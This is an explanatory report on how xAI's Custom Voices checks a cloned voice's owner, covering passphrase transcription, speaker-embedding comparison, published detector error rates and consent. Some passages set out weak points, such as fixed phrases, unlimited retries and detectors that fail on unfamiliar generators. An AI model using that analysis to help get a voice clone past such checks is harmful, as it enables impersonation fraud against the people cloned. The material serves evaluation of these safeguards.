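# How xAI's Custom Voices checks that a cloned voice belongs to the user

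## How Custom Voices makes a clone and checks the speaker

Custom Voices is a feature of xAI's developer platform that makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice, called a voice clone. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, sells access to its Grok models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to xAI's computers and receive the results. To make a clone, a customer opens the console, xAI's website for developers, and records about a minute of speech. The clone is ready in under two minutes, according to xAI's announcement, *Custom Voices*. It can read out any text the customer supplies or serve as the voice of an automated agent that talks with callers live. xAI suggests using it for support lines, audiobooks, game characters and an executive's speech in several languages.

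Speech in a cloned voice costs the same as speech in one of xAI's built-in voices. At launch, the rates were $4.20 per million characters of text read aloud and $3 per hour of live conversation, according to Carl Franzen of VentureBeat in *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price* (2026). Making a clone is free, and each customer team can keep up to 30.

A tool that copies a voice from a minute of audio could copy anyone who has been recorded, so xAI checks the speaker before it makes a clone. The speaker reads a short phrase aloud, and software compares that clip with the longer recording to see whether the same person is speaking in both.

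xAI released the feature on 1 May 2026. Published dates run from 30 April to 2 May, but xAI gives 1 May in its *Release Notes* (2026), and the launch post by xAI (2026) on the social network X carries a stamp of 11:23 PM on 1 May. The stamp has no time zone, which may account for some of the spread, since late evening in California is already the next morning in Europe. The company has changed its name twice since then, to SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, and to SpaceXSI in October, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

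### How a short recording becomes a voice

Text-to-speech software turns written text into spoken audio, and speech-to-text software transcribes speech. xAI opened its text-to-speech API to customers on 16 March 2026 and its speech-to-text API on 15 April. Custom Voices depends on both, using text-to-speech to produce the clone's speech and speech-to-text to check the speaker. Live agents use a third type of model, speech-to-speech, which responds to a caller's speech with speech of its own. xAI's current speech-to-speech model dates from 14 October 2026, and the company says in *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) that it responds in under a second.

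Voice cloning is text-to-speech in the voice of a particular person. It used to take hours of studio recordings, because the system had to learn everything from that one person's speech, including how English sounds. Developers now usually train a single model in advance on speech from a very large number of people. The model learns how spelling maps to sound, how sentences rise and fall, and how voices differ. The new recording then only has to supply what is particular to its speaker, such as pitch, timbre, accent and pace, and a few seconds of speech contain much of that.

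xAI has not described the design of its own model, but its advice to customers fits this picture. In its documentation, also titled *Custom Voices*, xAI warns that the clone will reproduce whatever is in the reference recording (the audio from which the clone is made). Someone who sounds as if they are reading a script will get a voice that sounds the same way. Echo from a hard-walled room carries over, as do fan noise and the thump of a "p" spoken too close to the microphone. xAI advises a customer who wants a support agent to record realistic support exchanges, greetings and sign-offs included, because the model copies delivery as well as timbre. Short samples are not peculiar to xAI: OpenAI also asks its API customers for "a short reference sample", together with a recording of consent.

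xAI's announcement says in one place that a clone needs "a few seconds" of audio and in another that it needs about a minute. The documentation sets no minimum and a maximum of 120 seconds. It warns that clips under 30 seconds may lack detail and recommends 90 seconds or more. A few seconds will therefore produce a clone, but a longer recording will produce a better one. (Franzen's article describes the reference clip as "as short as 120 seconds", but 120 seconds is the maximum.) xAI also promises a clone in under two minutes. That figure must either leave out the recording time or assume a shorter clip, because a 120-second recording, which follows xAI's advice, takes two minutes before any processing starts.

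The check on the speaker also relies on a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. A neural network produces the list. Its developers train it on many recordings of many people so that two clips of the same person give more similar lists than clips of different people, whatever words are spoken. This matters for Custom Voices because the phrase and the reference recording contain different words, so comparing their sound waves directly would show nothing useful.

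### The passphrase check

In the first step, the user reads a phrase shown in the console into the microphone. The sample phrase in the announcement is "My voice is my key". xAI's speech-to-text software transcribes the audio as it arrives and compares the transcript with the phrase. If the words match, the user moves on to the next step. xAI has not described what happens if they do not, though presumably the user has to read the phrase again.

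xAI describes what this step proves in more than one way. Its main account is that a match confirms "intent and presence". In a caption further down the announcement this becomes "your consent and presence", and in a mock-up of the console screen the user reads the phrase "to confirm your identity". These are different claims. Presence means that a person is speaking now and that the audio is not a playback or the output of a synthesiser, a property that engineers call liveness. Intent and consent concern what the person knows and agrees to. Identity is a matter of who the person is, and a transcript has no bearing on it, because the same sentence gives the same text whoever reads it. It seems fairest to go by xAI's fuller description, in which the first step covers presence and intent and the second step deals with whose voice it is.

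The step also requires a user who can read aloud. xAI lists making "personalized voices for individuals who have lost the ability to speak" among the feature's uses. Under the procedure as xAI describes it, such a person would have to make the clone before losing their speech, because they could not read the phrase afterwards. People who expect to lose their voice to illness sometimes record it in advance, and the feature could work well for them.

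This process applies to the console, where most customers create their clones. Customers with an Enterprise contract can also use a program to send xAI an audio file. Custom Voices is available only in the United States, excluding Illinois.

### The speaker comparison

The second step compares the clip of the user reading the passphrase with the reference recording from which xAI will make the clone. The software computes a speaker embedding for each recording and scores how similar the two embeddings are. If the score is high enough, xAI makes the clone; otherwise, the user should not get one. xAI says a pass confirms that the two clips "belong to the same person".

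Both steps use the passphrase clip. The first is meant to show that whoever spoke the clip is at the microphone and willing. The second is meant to show that the same person spoke the reference recording. If both conclusions are true, the person whose voice xAI copies is at the microphone and willing, which is what xAI wants to establish.

Suppose a manager wants to clone a colleague's voice from a recording of a talk the colleague gave. The manager reads the passphrase correctly, so the request passes the first step. The software then compares the manager's voice on the passphrase clip with the colleague's voice on the recording. The voices don't match, so xAI refuses the clone. Without the comparison, the request would have gone through. The comparison would be of little use by itself, however, because it doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to be cloned. The safeguard therefore depends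 on both steps working.

The software compares two clips the user supplies with each other, not with an identity document or an earlier recording of a known person. No step in xAI's description involves a name. xAI writes that its system verifies that "you're the voice owner", but here this can only mean that both clips contain the same voice.

A customer can edit a clone's name, description and other labels, but cannot replace its audio. To re-record, the customer has to delete the clone and create a new one, according to the documentation. This prevents a customer from passing the check with one recording and then substituting another under the same approved voice.

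xAI also relies on its contracts. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, the customer warrants, to the best of its knowledge, that it has obtained every consent needed for the material it submits. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids "deceptively impersonating a real person", and a customer who breaks it can lose the account. These rules give xAI grounds to act against a customer after the fact. They play no part in deciding whether a particular clone goes ahead.

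### A journalist's trial

Franzen tried the feature at launch. The console showed a series of voice sampling screens with "several passages of unrelated dialog" to read aloud. The clone sounded "eerily identical" to Franzen's voice and pronounced words that were not in the recording as Franzen would.

Franzen's test involved one person cloning their own voice, with no measurements. It is reasonable evidence that the clones are good and that a legitimate user can get through the process without much trouble. It provides no evidence about refusals, because Franzen does not report trying anyone else's voice, reading the wrong words, or being turned down. The article also does not separate the passphrase check from the other screens. The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech* outlines the two steps more clearly, but it relies on xAI's description and includes no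 trial.

Franzen read passages that the console supplied, a detail missing from xAI's account. xAI asks for "natural speech" in its announcement, and its documentation recommends speaking without a script for some uses. If xAI's software also checked that the reference recording contained the supplied passages, it would be much harder to substitute older audio, which would have the wrong words in it. But xAI describes matching words only for the passphrase, and it is unclear from Franzen's account whether anything checked the passages. They may have been there only to give users something to say.

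### What xAI has not published

xAI has explained the order of the steps and has said very little about how well they work. Its documentation, last updated on 15 October 2026, contains nothing about the passphrase check, and neither does an earlier version of the same documentation. The following details are also absent from the announcement, from the release notes up to 2 November 2026 and from the acceptable use policy:

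- Whether the phrase changes from one attempt to the next. The announcement contains a single sample. A phrase that nobody can know in advance is stronger evidence of a live speaker than one that stays the same.

- The threshold for a match, meaning how alike the two embeddings have to be. A strict threshold stops more impostors, and it also turns away more genuine users who have a cold or a poor microphone. A loose threshold has the opposite effect.

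- Error rates. There are two that matter. The false acceptance rate is the share of attempts that xAI should refuse but lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of legitimate attempts that it refuses. A reader would need both, measured at the same threshold, because a company can push either one close to zero by letting the other rise.

- Limits on retries. Suppose that a check wrongly accepts 1 improper attempt in 100. A person with one attempt has a 1% chance of getting past it. With 20 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, if the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts by one person are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure could be quite different, but an error rate per attempt means little to anyone who does not know how many attempts xAI allows.

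- Any synthetic-speech detector, which is software that estimates whether a person or a machine produced a piece of audio. Neither of the two steps, as xAI describes them, does this job.

- Any test by outsiders. xAI does not cite one for the check. It does cite outside results for its voice models: in the announcement of Grok Voice 3.0 it reports a score of 86.9 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and compares it with the scores of competing models from OpenAI and Google.

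Independent researchers would have some difficulty running the missing test. xAI's acceptable use policy bars users from circumventing its safeguards unless they belong to an "official Red Team" (a group xAI has authorised to attack its systems to find weaknesses) or have its written consent. A researcher could get a rough false rejection rate by cloning their own voice repeatedly and counting how often xAI wrongly refused. Measuring false acceptances means submitting attempts that ought to fail, which would probably require xAI's permission.

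xAI may well vary the phrase, cap the number of attempts or run a detector without announcing it. It would have a good reason to keep quiet, since details of a security check can help people get around it. That reason applies more strongly to the threshold or the workings of a detector than to error rates. Publishing a false acceptance rate would show customers and the public how much protection they are getting, while giving attackers little help.

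It is also unclear whether the check has changed since launch. xAI's release notes list no change to it, but on 17 September 2026 the company introduced a new speech-to-text model, Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0, which it describes as more accurate than the previous version. Since 2 October, xAI has sent all requests for the previous version to the new one. xAI has not said which model the passphrase check uses, but if it uses this one, its word matching has probably become more accurate too.

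## What xAI claims and what commentators said at launch

xAI makes a firm promise on the strength of these two steps. In its announcement, the company tells customers that "you can't clone a voice from a pre-existing recording" and, in the same sentence, that "you can't clone someone else's voice". It has edited the page since launch, because the text now mentions the "SpaceXSI console", a name that dates from October. The promise is still there.

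Few people outside xAI examined that promise at launch. Those who did held one or more of three views: that the check is a useful barrier with gaps, that nobody can judge it without error rates, and that it matters little because other companies also sell voice cloning.

### xAI's claim

The case for the promise is that an old recording of someone else will lack the passphrase, and that an impostor who reads it will fail the speaker comparison, as the manager in the earlier example did.

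That reasoning covers other people's voices well, but it covers old recordings less completely because they might be the user's own. A narrator who read the phrase aloud and then supplied last year's studio recording would pass both steps as xAI describes them, since the words would be right and the voices would match. To keep that recording out, the console would have to accept only reference recordings made in the console. Build Fast with AI's *xAI Voice Cloning API* (2026), a tutorial from a company that runs AI courses, treats this as the rule and lists it as a drawback for customers who already have good recordings of themselves. If the rule failed in this case, it would do little harm, because the narrator is cloning their own voice.

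The same tutorial also includes sample code that creates a clone by sending xAI an audio file, which seems to conflict with such a rule. The code uses the Enterprise API, for which xAI's documentation lists the file as the only required input. Yet xAI's announcement says that "every custom voice" goes through the two-stage check.

The word "can't" is also ambiguous. It could mean that xAI designed the system to refuse such clones, or that nobody will ever get one past it. xAI's description supports the first reading. The second would require a speaker comparison that never makes mistakes, and software that decides by a similarity score will make some.

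The Decoder reported that, according to xAI, the setup makes it "impossible" to clone existing recordings or another person's voice. The word is The Decoder's paraphrase and does not appear in xAI's announcement. The trade news site Social Media Today gave a much weaker version of the same announcement, reporting that xAI believes the process will "limit the capacity" of people to make replicas from recordings. The two articles appeared two days apart.

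### A useful barrier with gaps

Social Media Today wrote on 4 May that the check would help but "isn't foolproof", and that how it works in practice "remains to be seen". It did not describe how an impostor could get through, and its specific worries were about clones that pass the check properly. It said a customer could use one to misrepresent what the person says, and an employer might still hold the recordings after an employee has left. An employee who reads the passphrase approves the making of a clone, but it is much less clear that they approve everything the employer later has it say.

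S5 Labs, a small consultancy, argues in *xAI Ships Grok 4.3 and Custom Voices* (2026) that the check stops "most casual misuse", such as cloning a celebrity from a YouTube clip or a politician from footage of a speech. In those cases the would-be cloner has plenty of audio but no access to the person. The consultancy thinks the check does not stop insiders such as a family member, an executive's assistant or a stalker, who might have live access to the voice.

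S5 Labs does not explain how that access would help, but it has identified a real gap. Neither step checks whether the speaker was deceived or pressured into agreeing, which can happen even when the speaker is present and the voices match.

The S5 Labs article makes the check sound stronger than xAI's account does. It describes the phrase as randomly generated, which xAI does not state, and likens the check to the voice login that some banks use. A bank can compare the caller's voice with a voiceprint made when the customer enrolled, but xAI has no such voiceprint.

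Build Fast with AI reached a similar verdict, calling the check a "reasonable baseline safeguard" that "won't stop all abuse". It compared the check with self-certification, in which the user ticks a box to declare a right to clone the voice and no software tests the claim. xAI's check is harder to pass because the user must produce a live clip that matches the recording, which takes the right voice or some effort to imitate it.

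The point about effort makes this view persuasive. If most people tempted to misuse a voice have a recording but little determination, a check that turns them away does good even though others get through. But nobody in the launch coverage had figures on how much misuse is casual. A check can also stop a large share of attempts but prevent a much smaller share of the harm, because one persistent fraudster can use a single clone for hundreds of calls.

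### No verdict without error rates

Chatly, a software vendor, put the objection in one sentence of its launch article. xAI had not published "false-acceptance rates, anti-spoofing measures, or red-team results", it wrote, so outside researchers had not tested the company's claims. (Anti-spoofing measures are defences against played-back or synthetic speech.)

Suppose that 1,000 people each try once to clone a voice that is not theirs. About one would succeed if the false acceptance rate were 0.1%, and about 200 would if it were 20%. xAI's description is consistent with either rate, and so is Franzen's trial, in which a genuine user cloned his own voice. The objection also applies to the sympathetic commentators, since "most casual misuse" is a claim about quantity and S5 Labs offered no measurements to support it.

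Error rates would not settle all of these doubts, though, because some concern the design of the procedure. They would not establish whether a clone made through the Enterprise API route has to pass the check, and a false acceptance rate would not measure how often speakers had been tricked into reading the phrase. A single published figure could also make the system look more accurate than it is, because software that tells random strangers apart almost perfectly may do much worse with siblings or synthetic speech. A useful figure would have to come with an account of who or what the testers used as impostors.

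The one numerical result from the launch period concerns how real a clone sounds, not whether the voice belongs to the user. MindStudio's *xAI Grok Voice Clone vs. Google Voice Model* describes a blind listening test in which thousands of people heard a real voice and its Grok clone read the same passage, then voted on which was real. The vote split close to 50/50, with a slight majority choosing the clone. MindStudio, which sells a platform for building AI agents, attributes the test to xAI in one place and to a reviewer in another.

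Guessing would also produce an even split, so these listeners could not reliably pick out the real voice. The large number of votes makes that result solid for this pair of clips, but the test used only one voice, so it does not show that the result would hold for other speakers. The listeners also chose between two clips, which is a different task from judging whether a familiar person is really on the phone. The test did not measure how often the check fails. Its result does make failures more worrying, because people who receive a call from an unauthorized clone may not notice anything wrong.

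### Cloning is available elsewhere

Social Media Today, which doubted the check, also thought the check probably wouldn't matter much. It argued that AI tools will produce more deepfakes whatever xAI does, so the feature "isn't adding any major new safety risks", and that this kind of cloning may be "inevitable". S5 Labs called voice cloning "a commodity". Chatly listed alternatives, including Qwen3-TTS from the Chinese company Alibaba, which can clone a voice from three seconds of audio.

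On this view, someone xAI refuses can clone the voice with another supplier, leaving the victim no better off. The argument implies that xAI's safeguard does little to protect people, but it also undercuts criticism of xAI for releasing the product, since the same person could have made the clone before Custom Voices existed.

It depends on suppliers being more or less interchangeable, an assumption the trade press had already disputed. Biometric Update's *Voice AI expands attack surface for speaker biometrics as APIs proliferate* came out in April, before Custom Voices, when xAI's text-to-speech API offered five built-in voices and no cloning. The article treated each new voice product as adding to the problem, because competition lowers the cost and skill needed to clone a voice.

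Price gives that argument some support. Build Fast with AI reported that ElevenLabs, a leading voice-cloning company, charged $60 to $120 per million characters, or 14 to 28 times xAI's rate. The difference is trivial for a single scam call, since a 5,000-character script would cost about 2 cents at xAI and at most 60 cents at ElevenLabs. It could matter to someone producing fraudulent speech in bulk, who would find xAI unusually cheap if they could get past its check.

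The argument also weakens as more suppliers adopt their own checks, because someone xAI refuses then has fewer alternatives. S5 Labs wrote that liveness checks "are now the norm", and Chatly wrote that consent and liveness checks are becoming standard, though neither surveyed the market. Social Media Today described some level of verification at all the big platforms as the best case.

### How much the commentary is worth

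Most of the coverage did not assess the check. AlternativeTo's *xAI launches Custom Voices for instant voice cloning in TTS and agents* restated xAI's description, as The Decoder had. AI CERTs' *xAI's Voice Cloning API Redefines Rapid Speech Synthesis* reported that "experts urge stronger identity checks", but it deserves no weight because it named no expert and carried a disclaimer that AI may have generated some of the content.

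That leaves one trade news site, a consultancy, a training company and a software vendor. None of them claims expertise in speaker verification, and none reports trying to create a clone that the check should refuse.

No security researcher or voice actor appears to have commented on the check specifically, though voice actors were concerned about AI that week. BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026) reports that their trade association, NAVA, took the issue to Washington on 5 May with a survey of more than 1,000 professionals. In the survey, 21% had lost work to AI in the past year, up from 14% the year before, and nearly a third had received requests to license their voices for AI use, often for a one-time fee. xAI's check would not protect actors from poor licensing deals, because an actor who accepts one can read the passphrase in their own voice and pass.

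As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published outside test of the check and no reported misuse of a Custom Voices clone. This is mildly encouraging after seven months, but weak evidence that the check works. The target of a fraudulent call usually can't tell which company's software produced the voice, so misuse could occur without anyone tracing it to xAI. A small test posted on a personal blog or social network could also have gone largely unnoticed.

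Some of the distrust came from Grok's history of generating sexualised images. SpaceDaily reported a watchdog's estimate that Grok generated about three million of them in 11 days around the turn of the year. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued over such images in November. Biometric Update cited this history as grounds for expecting fraud with xAI's voice tools, and Franzen expected it to make some businesses hesitate. It is a fair reason to ask xAI for evidence, but it is not evidence about the voice check, which is a separate system with a different job.

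### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Does reading the passphrase show that the speaker is present and consents? xAI says that it confirms both. The insider cases raised by S5 Labs grant the presence and dispute the consent.

- Does the speaker comparison show whose voice it is? xAI's promise about other people's voices depends on this, and it is where the missing error rates matter most.

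- Does every clone pass through the check? xAI says so in its announcement, but its documentation for the Enterprise API route mentions an audio file and no passphrase.

- Does a check at one supplier reduce harm? Even a check that never failed would achieve little if the people it refused simply made their clones elsewhere.

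## Whether reading a passphrase shows that the speaker is present and agrees

xAI draws three conclusions from one short clip: that the speaker said the right words, that a living person said them just now, and that this person agrees to have their voice cloned. Speech-to-text software can establish that the words are right, give or take the occasional transcription mistake. The rest does not follow from a transcript. A live reading, an old recording and a synthetic voice can all produce the same text, and so can a willing speaker and a frightened one.

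To show that the speaker is present, xAI needs evidence of when the sound was made and whether a person made it. To show that the speaker agrees, it needs evidence of what they knew and whether they were free to refuse.

### Random and fixed phrases

An unpredictable phrase is a very good defence against old recordings. Suppose the console draws five words at random from a list of 2,000, which gives 2,000⁵, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶, possible phrases. The manager in the earlier example has a recording of a colleague's talk. If the talk lasted an hour, at 150 words a minute, it contains about 9,000 runs of five consecutive words. Even if every run were a possible phrase, the chance that the recording contains the requested one would be about 1 in 3.6 trillion.

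The software can accept small mismatches with little loss of this kind of protection. Speech-to-text makes mistakes, so requiring a perfect transcript would turn away some genuine users who have strong accents or are in noisy rooms. If the software accepted any reading with at least four of the five words right, 9,996 phrases would pass for each one requested (the phrase itself, plus 1,999 wrong words in each of five positions). The manager's chance would rise to about 1 in 360 million. xAI has not said how close the match must be.

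A fixed phrase gives no such protection, because a single recording of the colleague saying it would contain the right words every time. A short list of rotating sentences would be closer to a fixed phrase than to a random one, since regular users of the console would soon see most of them.

xAI has not said whether its own phrase, "My voice is my key" in the sample, ever varies. A customer could probably find out by starting the process a few times and comparing the phrases.

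An unpredictable phrase is strong evidence that the audio is new, but much weaker evidence that a person spoke it, because modern speech synthesis can produce requested words in a particular person's voice.

### How software tests for a live speaker

According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025), researchers showed in the 1990s that a recording could fool early voice-login systems, which had no good way to tell it from a live speaker. Engineers now have several tests for whether a speaker is live, which deal with different parts of the problem.

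Playback detection looks for signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker. A replayed recording carries the loudspeaker's tone and the echo of a second room, and software can learn to recognise both. Researchers treat this as a separate task from detecting synthetic speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) distinguishes datasets of replayed speech from datasets of synthetic speech, and ASVspoof, a long-running public competition, gave the two tasks separate tracks in 2021. A detector that detects synthetic speech well may therefore be poor at detecting playback.

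Synthetic-speech detectors look for traces that a speech generator leaves in the audio. Developers train them on many genuine and machine-made clips. Most are built to analyse a complete file, and *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes live streaming audio as understudied. This need not be much of a problem for xAI, because although its software transcribes the passphrase as the audio arrives, a detector could wait a few seconds for the clip to end.

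A system can also withdraw the phrase if the speaker does not begin within a few seconds, which limits how long anyone has to prepare audio. However, a time limit does not show whether the speaker is a person or a machine, and a very short one penalises slow readers.

Trusted hardware protects the audio between the microphone and the server. A device with a secure chip can digitally sign the audio as it captures it, so the server can tell that the audio came from that microphone and that nobody has altered it since. The server can't tell from the signature what made the sound, so the system still needs the other tests. xAI's console is a website that customers open on their own computers, so requiring special hardware would probably exclude many of them.

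xAI's announcement mentions none of these tests, unless transcribing the phrase in real time counts as a form of timing.

### How well synthetic-speech detectors work

If xAI uses random phrases, a synthetic-speech detector would be the most valuable addition. Its value would depend on its accuracy, and published results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

Most studies report an equal error rate. A detector scores each clip against a threshold, as the speaker comparison does, and a stricter threshold catches more synthetic clips but also flags more genuine ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic clips wrongly passed equals the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged. A rate of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than chance.

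The best results come from commercial products. Podonos ranks detectors on 4,524 English clips, half genuine and half from about 25 speech generators, and keeps the answers private. In the ranking released on 29 October 2026, two detectors from Neural Defend each made three mistakes, an accuracy of 99.93% (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*). Thirteen of the 28 systems scored at least 95%, compared with two of eight in May.

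Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, but Podonos did the scoring, so the result deserves some weight. There are two reasons to expect worse performance on a passphrase:

- All the genuine speech came from three public collections that speech researchers use widely. A detector might do well partly because it has learned what those collections sound like, whereas xAI's users record themselves in their own rooms on their own equipment.

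- The clips averaged 4.8 seconds. Five words take about two seconds to say, which gives a detector less to work with. One commercial product declined to judge any clip shorter than 1.5 seconds.

The choice of detector also matters. One commercial detector in the ranking passed 30.5% of the synthetic clips as genuine, and another flagged 53.7% of the genuine clips as synthetic. Of the 11 detectors anyone can download, nine scored between 48% and 63% on a test where guessing would score about 50%.

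A detector trained only on public data can also be strong. *Teffic-Audio* (Amphion Team, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.454% across 14 test sets for one such detector. However, its training data included the official training portions of some of the same benchmarks, so the tests were not wholly unfamiliar. The 14 sets belong to a public leaderboard whose creators found in *Speech DF Arena* (2025) that many systems had high error rates on material unlike their training data.

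*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop directly. The latest edition of the competition drew 53 teams and used speech from almost 2,000 people, who recorded themselves on their own equipment. Afterwards, the organisers invited five leading teams to run their detectors on other datasets, and four accepted. The table gives the range of the four teams' equal error rates.

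| Test data | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic speech | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, synthetic speech over phone and internet lines | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| In-the-Wild, clips of public figures from the internet | 6.9–14.7% |

The 2015 result is the most surprising because all four detectors had error rates above 10% on clips from generators about a decade old. Unfamiliar material seems to cause errors even when it was made with primitive technology. The generators may not be the only cause, since the genuine speech in the older ASVspoof datasets also came from a different source.

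Detectors also make many errors on speech from new generators. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight published detection models, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent generators. The best had an equal error rate of 28.98%, and still 26.7% on clips without compression, added noise or similar processing. Four had error rates of 47% or more, according to the paper's table, though Sharma and Wang put the number at five. These were research models that anyone can download, like most of those that did badly in the Podonos ranking, so the result is stronger evidence against free detectors than against the best commercial ones.

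Developers can close part of the gap by training a detector on speech from the generator it needs to catch. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodaev and colleagues (2026) calculated upper limits on how often one detector would mistake the output of six text-to-speech systems for genuine speech. The limits ranged from 14% to 52% at first, and from 6% to 27% after extra training on a sample of each system's output. The true error rates could be well below these limits. xAI can generate unlimited training speech from its own models, but it would have to keep collecting samples from other developers' models.

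General-purpose audio models would need further training to serve as an alternative. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of two models that take in sound and answer in text. Each model received a reference recording and a second clip, and had to classify the clip as coming from the same speaker, a different person or a machine. Without training for the task, the models were right 27.71% and 43.75% of the time, which is near chance for a three-way choice. Training raised both to about 85%, and further changes brought one to 89.3%. The synthetic speech for both training and testing came from ASVspoof 5, so accuracy might well fall on other data.

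Equal error rates also tend to make a detector look more accurate than it would be in use, because researchers set the threshold after learning which clips are genuine, while a company has to choose one in advance. Wang and colleagues examined the competition entry that was best at separating genuine from synthetic speech. At many preset thresholds, it would have either accepted or rejected every clip. A simple rescaling of its scores largely fixed this, but a company would have to notice the problem first.

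Suppose 10,000 genuine users and 100 people with synthetic clips each make one attempt. A detector with a 3.3% error rate in both directions would reject 330 genuine users and accept about three synthetic clips. At a 26.6% error rate, it would reject 2,660 users and accept about 27 clips.

Some of these errors are probably unavoidable. Simon King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, writes that detection "will never be perfect" and that every detector will flag some genuine speech. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) considers speech from a previously unseen type of generator one of the field's fundamental difficulties. Ordinary audio software may also make false alarms more common. Wang and colleagues point out that AI tools that clean up a recording can leave traces similar to those of a speech generator, so a genuine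 user with noise-reduction software might fail the check.

A well-maintained commercial detector would probably stop most synthetic clips. xAI's claim that the speaker is present would be fairly strong if it combined such a detector with a random phrase, but weak if it used a fixed phrase and no detector.

### What agreement requires

Even if the phrase were random, the detector never made a mistake and the speaker were certainly at the microphone, xAI would know that a living person had just read some words aloud, but not why they did so.

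Reading a phrase on request shows that the speaker intended to read it. To consent to cloning, the speaker also has to know that the recording will be used to make a synthetic voice, have a reasonable idea of who will control that voice and what they will do with it, and be free to refuse.

Even when the passphrase check works as designed, the speaker may not have given free and informed consent. An employee may feel unable to refuse a manager's request for a recording. Someone else may have been misled about its purpose. Another speaker may have been told in good faith that the recording is for "a voice project", but not clearly enough to realise that the finished clone can say anything its owner types.

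Many users open the console alone, choose to create a voice and read the phrase. Those actions leave little doubt that they consent, so the wording of the phrase adds little. The wording matters more when one person operates the console and another speaks. The speaker may learn everything else about the process from the operator, so the phrase is xAI's best chance to inform the speaker directly.

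The passphrase "My voice is my key" does little to tell speakers what they are agreeing to, because it mentions neither cloning nor any use of the voice. It sounds like a login phrase, and xAI's caption about confirming identity strengthens that impression, so a speaker could reasonably think they were only proving who they are. The console may explain the purpose elsewhere on the screen, but a speaker who is not looking at the screen would miss it.

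The speaker could instead read a statement that names the purpose, such as "I agree that Acme may make a synthetic copy of my voice and use it to answer customer calls." A speaker who understands the language would almost certainly learn from this what the recording is for, and someone who had heard a different story would have a chance to stop and ask. In a later dispute, the recording would show which company and use the speaker had named. xAI could check the words with the same speech-to-text software it uses now.

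The statement also has limits. Someone who reads the language poorly may pronounce the words without understanding them, and the speaker would learn very little from a statement that allowed use "for any purpose". Nor does it protect people who are pressured into reading, because they couldn't refuse an explicit statement any more than a neutral phrase. The explicit recording could even be used against them later as proof that they agreed.

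A standard statement is also predictable, so on its own it would be as vulnerable to old recordings as a fixed phrase. xAI could fix this by adding random words at the end. The 19-word statement above and five random words would take about ten seconds to read, compared with two seconds for the random words alone. The extra time seems a small burden for a voice that a company may use for years.

Pressure on the speaker is much harder to deal with. xAI could contact the speaker through their own phone or email account and let them cancel the clone in private. But it would need to know who the speaker is, and it does not ask for a name during the check.

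## Whether comparing two recordings shows whose voice it is

xAI relies on the speaker comparison to keep its promise that customers can't clone someone else's voice. Researchers have studied the same task for more than two decades under the name speaker verification, and their results give a fair idea of what xAI's version is likely to do well and badly.

### From two recordings to one score

A neural network turns each recording into a speaker embedding. The network in *FineSpeaker* (2026), for example, describes the voice in slices of about 20 milliseconds and averages those descriptions over the whole clip.

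The numbers in an embedding can serve as the coordinates of an arrow, and clips of one person should give arrows that point in nearly the same direction. The networks that Samsung researchers tested in *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) produce 192 or 256 numbers per clip, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

The usual score is cosine similarity. The software scales each embedding to a length of 1, multiplies them number by number, and adds up the results. The score is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

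Suppose the passphrase clip gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the reference recording gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). The score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. If the reference recording instead gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the software accepts the first pair and rejects the second.

A score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the speakers are the same. Each network has its own scale, so a threshold that is strict for one may be loose for another. xAI has not said whether it uses cosine similarity.

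### Choosing a threshold

A person's voice varies from day to day, and some people sound alike. The scores of genuine pairs (two clips of one person) therefore overlap with those of impostor pairs (clips of two people), so no threshold separates them perfectly.

Suppose a developer tests ten genuine pairs and ten impostor pairs. The three lowest genuine scores are 0.52, 0.61 and 0.66, and the other seven are above 0.7. The three highest impostor scores are 0.53, 0.58 and 0.68, and the other seven are below 0.5.

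| Threshold | Genuine pairs refused | Impostor pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.6 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The middle column shows false rejections and the last column shows false acceptances. Both rates are 10% at a threshold of 0.6, so this system has an equal error rate of 10%. xAI could reasonably choose a stricter threshold, because a customer who is wrongly refused can record again, while a person whose voice xAI wrongly clones may never find out.

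Retries weaken the protection. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 30 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

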